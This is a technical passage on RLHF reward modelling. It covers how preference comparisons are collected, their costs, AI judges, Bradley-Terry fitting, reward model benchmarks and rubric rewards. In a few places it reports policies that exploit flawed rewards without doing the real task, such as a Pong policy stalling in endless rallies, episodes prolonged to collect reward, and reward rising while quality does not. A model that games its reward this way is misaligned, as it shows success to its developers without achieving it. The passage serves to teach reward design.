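The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro policy learned from 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Because there was no true reward to measure the results against, the evidence is a set of videos.

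### What to show and what to ask

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced design choices one at a time, using simulated judges, to find out which ones mattered. Replacing clips with single frames, which they tried only on the robots, made each comparison much less informative. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, while the judging time for longer clips grew roughly in line with their length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked about whole attempts, for less than ten times as much human time.

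For language models, people usually compare whole responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's collection of human judgments, one of the largest recent public ones. On average, its annotators had to read 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each before choosing. That is roughly 1,000 words, or about four minutes of reading.

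Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because the comparisons were more consistent. Their ablation removed that advantage by training the reward model to predict each clip's exact true reward, which contains no human inconsistency and more information than a comparison. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the rewards were clipped to a narrow range.

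Human scores can also be inconsistent, since one person's 5 may be another's 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the drawback of ratings, and notes that a plain comparison may hide how strong the preference is. Graded comparisons are a compromise, and Wang and colleagues used them by having annotators choose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justify their choice in one or two sentences. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone still reduces such answers to a chosen and a rejected response for training.

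The grades may be unreliable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one vendor mostly called a response "better", while those from another, who judged the multilingual tasks, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think the vendors may have trained their staff differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

Ranking several responses together yields more comparisons per response read than judging them in separate pairs. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But these comparisons overlap. Nine responses can be put in 362,880 different orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880, or 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. Lambert explains that shuffling such pairs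 into the training data as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

### Which outputs to compare

Most pairs of outputs would improve the reward model little, because it can already predict which output a person would prefer. To find more informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the human judgments. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

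Suppose the three models put the probability that a person will choose the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance of these predictions is 0.107, and the person's answer will show that at least one model is wrong. For another pair, all three models predict 0.5, so the average is the same but the variance is zero. The models agree that the two clips are equally likely to be chosen, and one more answer is unlikely to change that.

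Choosing comparisons by disagreement had mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation.

A larger version has since worked much better, at least with simulated judges. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added an ensemble of 100 small networks to a reward model for a 9-billion-parameter language model. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm selected for comparison the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers.

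*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) concludes that comparing a model's most probable outputs is a poor use of labels when the model strongly favours a few outputs of nearly equal quality. In that case, choosing pairs for the information they provide leads to a much better policy. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses past comparisons to identify where the reward is still uncertain and gives the policy a bonus for exploring there.

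The outputs should also resemble those that the policy will produce during training. Lambert loosely calls such data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current family of models, though not necessarily from the latest version. A public dataset can't match every policy. For example, the responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference* come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and a newer model may make mistakes that none of them made.

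### When to ask again

Christiano and colleagues spread their questions over the whole run. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy that moved at random. After that, the rate fell as training went on. On Atari it was proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after 5 million frames and was down to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on while leaving some judgments for situations it only reached later. The Atari reward model also trained on just the latest 3,000 judgments, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

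Collecting every judgment at the start worked badly. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Even so, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still collect their comparisons once, from fixed policies. One reason is that commercial labelling is hard to pause and restart. In Lambert's account, a vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the first batches while they refine the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, they may have to keep paying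 for comparisons of outputs from a model they no longer trust. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 rounds.

Asghari and colleagues tested how much collecting comparisons frequently during training reduces the number needed. Their offline method gathered all its comparisons from the starting policy. A periodic method retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online method updated both after every 64. When it also selected informative pairs, the online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to each reinforcement signal.

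The judge in these experiments was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. It sampled each choice from its predicted probabilities, so its answers were noisy, but fatigue and misread instructions didn't add further errors, as they can with human raters. It also answered immediately. A team that waits a week for each batch can't update after every 64 answers and would probably gain less.

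### What a comparison costs

An Atari run in the 2017 experiments lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips contained about five hours of play, or 0.55% of the total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. The reduction is about 180-fold compared with having people watch all of the play, and about 9,000-fold compared with asking them for a reward at every step.

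Collecting 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run took a day and cost about $25. Because the two costs were already similar, Christiano and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further reducing the number of comparisons.

The Atari comparisons cost less than a cent each, but for language models Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. People now have to read for minutes instead of watching for seconds, and harder tasks require specialists. Wang and colleagues' vendors recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and people who had worked in software engineering for code. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. At $1 to $10 per comparison, it would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons.

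### AI judges in place of people

Lambert estimates that a language model can judge comparisons for less than a cent each. At that price, 100,000 comparisons would cost under $1,000, compared with at least $100,000 for human judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a more modest cost ratio of ten to one and says that AI judges agree with people 85–90% of the time. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default, although the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

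The simplest method is to give the judge a prompt, two responses and instructions on how to compare them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use, also gave the judge a principle drawn at random from a written list and asked which response followed it better. Some comparisons need no judge. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, the developer can generate one poem with this instruction and one without it, and label the first as the better answer.

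Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise but more bias. This difference affects what the reward model learns, but the agreement rate doesn't measure it. If a judge makes random mistakes in 10% of comparisons, the mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if the judge makes all of those mistakes by preferring the longer answer, the reward model will learn to prefer longer answers, and so will the policy.

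Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. AI judges can also favour whichever response comes first. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains a judge on 50,000 comparisons written by another model, controls for this by testing every pair in both orders. People seem less prone to this bias. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, their average preference between the first and second response was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

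Developers can also use a small number of human judgments to guide a large number of AI ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this in eight rounds:

1. People carefully checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines and AI tools where helpful but making the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trained on AI-labelled comparisons was tested on the human set.
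3. For each comparison in the human set that the model got wrong, the program looked for up to eight similar ones in a large unlabelled pool. If the model was right but unsure, it looked for fewer: four at a confidence of 60%, and one at 90%.
4. Several language models labelled these new comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones in the prompt as examples, and a vote decided the result.

This produced about a million comparisons. Liu and colleagues then used the resulting reward models to filter tens of millions more without further human work. They attribute the quality of the final reward models to this curation as well as to the amount of data. Their tests support using human labels, human-guided AI labels and a strict protocol.

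Some developers skip the collection step. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses one of Liu and colleagues' reward models unchanged. It takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of human comparisons, but doesn't train on the dataset's human judgments. This is by far the cheapest option, but the reward model is fitted without any outputs from the policy it scores.

### When labellers disagree

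When fitting the reward model, Christiano and colleagues allowed for disagreement by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a single careless answer about an obvious pair could greatly affect the fit.

Later projects more often ask several people and filter the answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale where negative numbers favour the first response. Wang and colleagues kept the three answers closest to each other and rounded their average. If five people answered −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the first three would remain, and their average of −1.67 would round to −2, or "Response 1 is better". If the three closest answers were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair. Pairs whose remaining answers averaged to a tie stayed in the published data but not in the training set. Agreement among the remaining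 answers was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, partly because of the filtering.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three annotators per pair and discarding any pair with less than 70% agreement. Since two out of three is 67%, this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response 75% of the time. All three then agree on 44% of pairs, and they are right on about 96% of those. A majority vote would keep every pair and be right 84% of the time.

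The money may be better spent on more labels than on cleaner ones. For the price of three judgments on each of 100,000 pairs, a developer could buy one judgment on each of 300,000. A judgment that is right with probability q carries 1 − H(q) bits, with H as in the previous section. By this measure, the 300,000 single judgments contain about 57,000 bits and the 44,000 unanimous pairs about 34,000. The calculation unrealistically assumes that every pair is equally hard. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreements because they suspected that the task was too subjective or that someone had overlooked something important, and more pairs like these may not help much.

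Filtering also treats disagreement as error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgments, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. An outlier is probably a mistake if the judgments are evidence about which answer is correct, but deleting the minority's answers is harder to justify if annotators have some authority over how the model should behave. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open problem in the field.

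An AI judge may give different answers when asked about the same pair twice, and its preferences can be circular. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each pair several times and take the majority answer. Suppose that response A beats B in five out of five votes, B beats C in four, and C beats A in three. Their method accepts the clearest results first, so it ranks A above B and B above C. That ranking puts A above C, so the method overrules the narrow vote for C over A.

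### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on the range of behavior the reward model has to judge. Teaching one robot a single trick took 900, while a reward model for a general assistant has to judge responses to anything users might ask.

| Project | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one robot task | 700 | Mostly contractors |
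| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 | Contractors |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 | Three to five people per pair |
| *RightDiff* | 50,000 | A language model |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommended size | 100,000–500,000 | People or a language model |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million, selected from 40 million | Mostly language models, guided by people |

Collecting more comparisons doesn't reliably help. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a substantial increase in comparisons brought insignificant gains, which they attribute to the methods of the time. They predict that their own algorithm would need a million comparisons to match offline RLHF with a billion. This prediction relies on extending the offline curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion, a factor of 5,000, so it is much less certain than the tenfold reduction in comparisons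 they measured.

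## Fitting the reward model and testing it before use

Reinforcement learning requires a number for each response, but comparisons record only choices between responses. The standard way to convert these choices into numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a hidden strength p, which is always positive, and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability

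P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A response that is three times as strong as another should therefore win three times out of four. Neural networks more naturally output numbers of either sign, so Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the response's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

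Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1.1 gives 75% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

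loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a binary classifier. The input is a pair of responses, the label is the one the person chose, and the difference between the scores is the log odds. The network scores each response separately, so the developer can later use it to score a single response.

Suppose the reward model gives a detailed summary of the beach post a score of 1.2 and a vague one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that the labeller will prefer the detailed summary with probability 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller does prefer it, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller prefers the vague one.

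The gradient is equally simple. With P for the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice,

∂loss/∂r(chosen) = −(1 − P) and ∂loss/∂r(rejected) = 1 − P

When the labeller agrees with the model, training pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.31. When the labeller disagrees, it pushes them together with a force of 0.69, so an unexpected answer has more than twice the effect. If 69 out of 100 labellers choose the detailed summary, the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. The model can therefore learn how much better one summary is than another, even though each labeller only chooses between them. If all 100 choose the same summary, the gap grows without limit unless the developer stops training or penalises large weights.

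The gradient also shows why Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers. At a gap of 8, one wrong answer pushes back with a force of almost 1, while each correct answer contributes only 0.0003. Their allowance changes the prediction to

P = 0.9 σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

which never falls below 5%. The push from the same wrong answer is then about 0.006.

Other variants of the loss use more of the labellers' feedback. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside σ, so that a response rated "much better" needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The Plackett-Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With two responses, it is the same as Bradley-Terry.

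### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the reward model's predictions. The model could score the two beach summaries 1.2 and 0.4, or 5.2 and 4.4, and fit the data equally well. The average score may therefore differ arbitrarily between prompts.

Suppose the responses to one prompt score 5.2 and 4.4, and the responses to another score 1.2 and 0.4. If the baseline is the average of all four, 2.8, the advantages are +2.4, +1.6, −1.6 and −2.4. Training then reinforces the worse response to the first prompt and discourages the better response to the second. These errors cancel over many samples, but they add a lot of noise. Using a separate baseline for each prompt, as GRPO does, removes the constant difference between the prompts and leaves advantages of +0.4 and −0.4 for each.

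Developers also normalise the scores. Christiano and colleagues gave the rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. The spread matters because doubling every score doubles the size of the policy's updates and halves the relative weight of any penalty for moving away from the starting point.

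Adding a constant to the reward can do more harm when the reward arrives at every step. Adding 1 to each step's reward doesn't affect a comparison between two clips of equal length. But if episodes can end early, the policy earns more reward by making them last longer, whatever people thought of its behaviour.

### One scale for everyone

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single strength, the same for every judge, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The UCLA ECE RLHF Reading Group's *Instruction Tuning & Reward Models* explains that when the data contain a cycle, the model treats it as noise and fits a compromise. That is reasonable if the cycle comes from careless judgments, but less so if people are trading off different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety.

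Averaging over people who disagree can also hide what they want. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A a score of 0.27, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.27. A policy trained to maximise this score will learn to write A, the last choice of 40% of the labellers, even though C is nobody's last choice. The scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and answered at random with a slight lean towards A. As *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes, a single score inevitably compresses differing preferences, though such models remain standard in RLHF.

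OpenAI tested how well its reward models predicted the preferences of new people by splitting InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% for labellers in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so it gives little indication of how well the models would predict the wider public's preferences.

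### Building the model

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with one that has a single output. They read that output at the response's final token, where the hidden state can reflect the whole text. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the new layer needs about 4,096 weights. The remaining billions of weights come from the pretrained model, and training usually adjusts them too.

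The choice of starting model therefore matters a great deal. InstructGPT's reward model started from a supervised fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of that size could be unstable. NVIDIA instead used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). NVIDIA fitted it to 82,000 comparisons and made some of them harder by taking the good response from a weaker model and the bad one from a stronger model that had answered a slightly different question.

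In NVIDIA's tests, reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark described below. The smaller ones gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality. A newer starting model wasn't always better. Qwen3-14B, which had been trained to reason, scored 91.7% with its reasoning mode off but only 46.4% with it on, which is worse than guessing. NVIDIA suspects that training focused on maths and code had made it less suitable for judging general preferences.

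In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models under controlled conditions and found that skills carry over from the starting model. On maths, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Unwanted traits also carry over. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines this in ten open reward models, all built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3.

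Most developers train the reward model on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, and NVIDIA also got its best results that way. Malik and colleagues found that two passes can also work well, since eight of their eighteen best models had gone through the data twice. Christiano and colleagues instead held back part of the data and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on that part between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also averaged the scores of several reward models, after normalising each model's scores so that none would dominate just because its numbers were larger.

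### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The simplest test is to set aside some comparisons and count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. The result can't reach 100%, because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and the UCLA group puts typical disagreement at 25–30%.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other. A perfect model would always predict the majority's choice. If every pair is equally hard, 72.6% agreement means that each labeller sides with the majority 84% of the time, so the perfect model would score 84%. But if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, it would score only 73%. The 72.4% that OpenAI measured could therefore be close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it. A developer can narrow this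 range by having several people judge each held-out pair.

Held-out comparisons also come from the same prompt source and labellers as the training data, and often have the same quirks. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, a reward model that only measures length will do well on this test.

### Benchmarks of reward models

Reward models can also be tested on comparisons from public benchmarks. The first of these, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. The best models now score so highly on it that it barely distinguishes them. The results below are from Liu and colleagues, and all the models in the table belong to their Skywork-Reward series.

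| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion (earlier version) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, trained on all 40 million comparisons | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |

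The 27-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are less than a point apart on RewardBench but 15 points apart on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices subtle differences in content and ignores differences in style. On RM-Bench, even the smallest model in the table beats the largest. Small gaps mean little, however, because reported scores for the same model can differ. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists the 27-billion-parameter model at 70.0 on RM-Bench rather than 67.6.

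Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in other benchmarks. Models that did well on the original typically score about 20 points lower. The leading models are weakest at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The best score among the models tested was 66.3% in this area.

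One part of the benchmark includes prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and that gap should be larger than the differences among the correct colours' scores. Otherwise, the policy might learn to always name the same colour.

### Best-of-n trials

A benchmark tests the reward model on other models' responses. In a best-of-n trial, the policy writes n responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the developer checks how good the selected responses are. This requires no training, and it shows whether high scores go to good responses when the reward model has many to choose from. (Picking the best of n is itself a mild form of optimisation, to which a later section returns.)

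Malik and colleagues ran such trials with 113 reward models. One 8-billion-parameter policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that higher scores on its own test are associated with better selections in maths and code.

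### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If all of a policy's responses receive nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, taken over the responses the policy currently writes:

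V = E[ (r(y) − mean r)² ]

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof starts from the fact that a low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training starts.

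Two invented reward models, Flat and Steep, illustrate the result. Both score the three summaries from the earlier examples, which open with "Going", "First" and "Nervous".

| | "Going" | "First" | "Nervous" | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Flat's scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00004 |
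| Steep's scores | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.07 |

Flat is perfectly accurate, but the average updates it produces to the three raw scores are only −0.0028, +0.0012 and +0.0016. Steep wrongly ranks "First" below "Going", but its average updates are much larger, at −0.028, −0.048 and +0.076. At the start of training, true quality rises about 12 times as fast with Steep as with Flat.

Multiplying Flat's scores by 100 would solve the problem here, but normalising them doesn't always solve it. Flat may give gibberish a 0 and a professional writer's summary a 1. Its scores then look well spread over a broad collection of texts, but not over the texts this policy writes. GRPO usually divides the advantages by the spread within each group of responses, which would enlarge Flat's small differences along with any noise in them. Razin and colleagues still found that their theory's implications held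 for GRPO too.

Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
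|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate, but true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. The advantage disappeared with longer training, as true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

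After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Only a handful of reward models were tested, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. The table also shows that the usual kind of test can mislead. The reward model that was not trained on the policy's own responses was the most accurate of the trained ones in that test, but the least accurate on the responses it would have to score.

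A reward model with high variance but low accuracy doesn't help either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but true quality did not. The best reward model depended on the policy.

Other papers have applied the idea to rewards in general. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster training and better results. The noise averages to zero, so it can't help tell good responses from bad ones, and the improvement probably has another cause.

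### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark won't necessarily produce a good policy, though a low score is a useful warning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. NVIDIA similarly found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not necessarily produce the best one.

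Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that started from the same model as the policy and learned from the same prompts all raised that average to about 60, although their own scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the starting model or the prompts differed, and some of the top-scoring reward models brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

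The same problem affects reward models that write out their judgment (covered in the next section). *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models whose scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. The policy trained with one kept improving, but the policy trained with the other collapsed while its reward was still rising.

This may be partly because accuracy counts every error equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some errors are harmless and others speed up training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the excellent response has an advantage of 1.8 and the mediocre one 1.6. Each update is also proportional to the response's probability, so the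 mediocre response's raw score (logit) rises about nine times as fast. The policy can then get stuck on mediocre responses for a long time. A reward model that mistakenly scored the mediocre response −1 would prevent this.

Shang and colleagues used this to design a new accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all score below the policy's current average, since training will discourage them anyway. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks do.

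Mediocre responses are also a danger when automatic checks give partial credit. Shang and colleagues gave a policy prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both taught it both. In other cases partial credit worked better, because the policy met both constraints by chance too rarely to learn from the combined reward.

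## Reward models that write out their judgment

A scalar reward model returns only a number, so it can't write out its reasoning before scoring a response or explain the score. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer, so it can write an analysis of the response before giving a verdict. DeepSeek's June technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes replacing scalar reward models with this approach for tasks that are hard to verify, using the policy itself as the judge.

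Training a generative reward model requires no new loss. The developer puts a prompt x and two responses, A and B, into one text, asks which response is better, and treats the person's choice as the next token:

loss = −log π(choice | instructions, x, A, B)

A generative reward model is trained with the loss from supervised fine-tuning. If people also wrote down their reasons, the model can learn to write reasons before its choice. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same human preferences. The generative model ranked responses clearly better, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train policies. They attributed the smaller advantage to how developers usually turn a written verdict into a reward.

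### From a verdict to a number

The simplest way to get a reward from the judge is to ask it for a mark out of ten. Another is to also show it a reference response and use the probability it assigns to the verdict "this one is better". That probability becomes less useful once the judge has written out its reasoning. Suppose it would have been 0.7 without the reasoning. After the judge writes that only one summary mentions the request for tips, the probability of the verdict that matches is close to 1, so a narrow win earns nearly the same reward as a clear one.

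A rubric splits the verdict into parts. It is a list of criteria with weights, often written for a single prompt, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general reward as the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, give faults a negative weight and divide by the total positive weight:

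reward = Σ wₖ zₖ / Σ (positive wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Here are two summaries of the beach post. Summary A is "Nervous about his first real date tomorrow and wants tips." Summary B is "Cycling to the beach tomorrow with his partner of three years and wants tips."

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
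| States that this is his first real date | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions that he wants tips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions cycling to the beach | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misstates his relationship with the girl | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sum | | 8 | 1 |
| Reward (sum divided by 10) | | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With the average as the baseline, the advantages are +0.35 and −0.35. Without the negative criterion, summary B would earn 0.5 and the advantages would shrink to +0.15 and −0.15. The request for tips adds 0.3 to both rewards, so it doesn't change the advantages.

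More criteria stop mattering in this way as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a model tighten any criterion that all the sampled responses meet and relax any that none of them meet. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, their method averaged 66.4 on seven benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for training with fixed rubrics and 50.5 before training. The method also included a form of self-distillation, so the changing rubric accounts for only part of the gain.

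According to *Open Rubric System*, scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a judge can tell them apart and leaves the reward open to gaming. The alternative is to compare them with each other. In the first of Wang and colleagues' two methods, the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response earns

reward = 0.1 × number of wins

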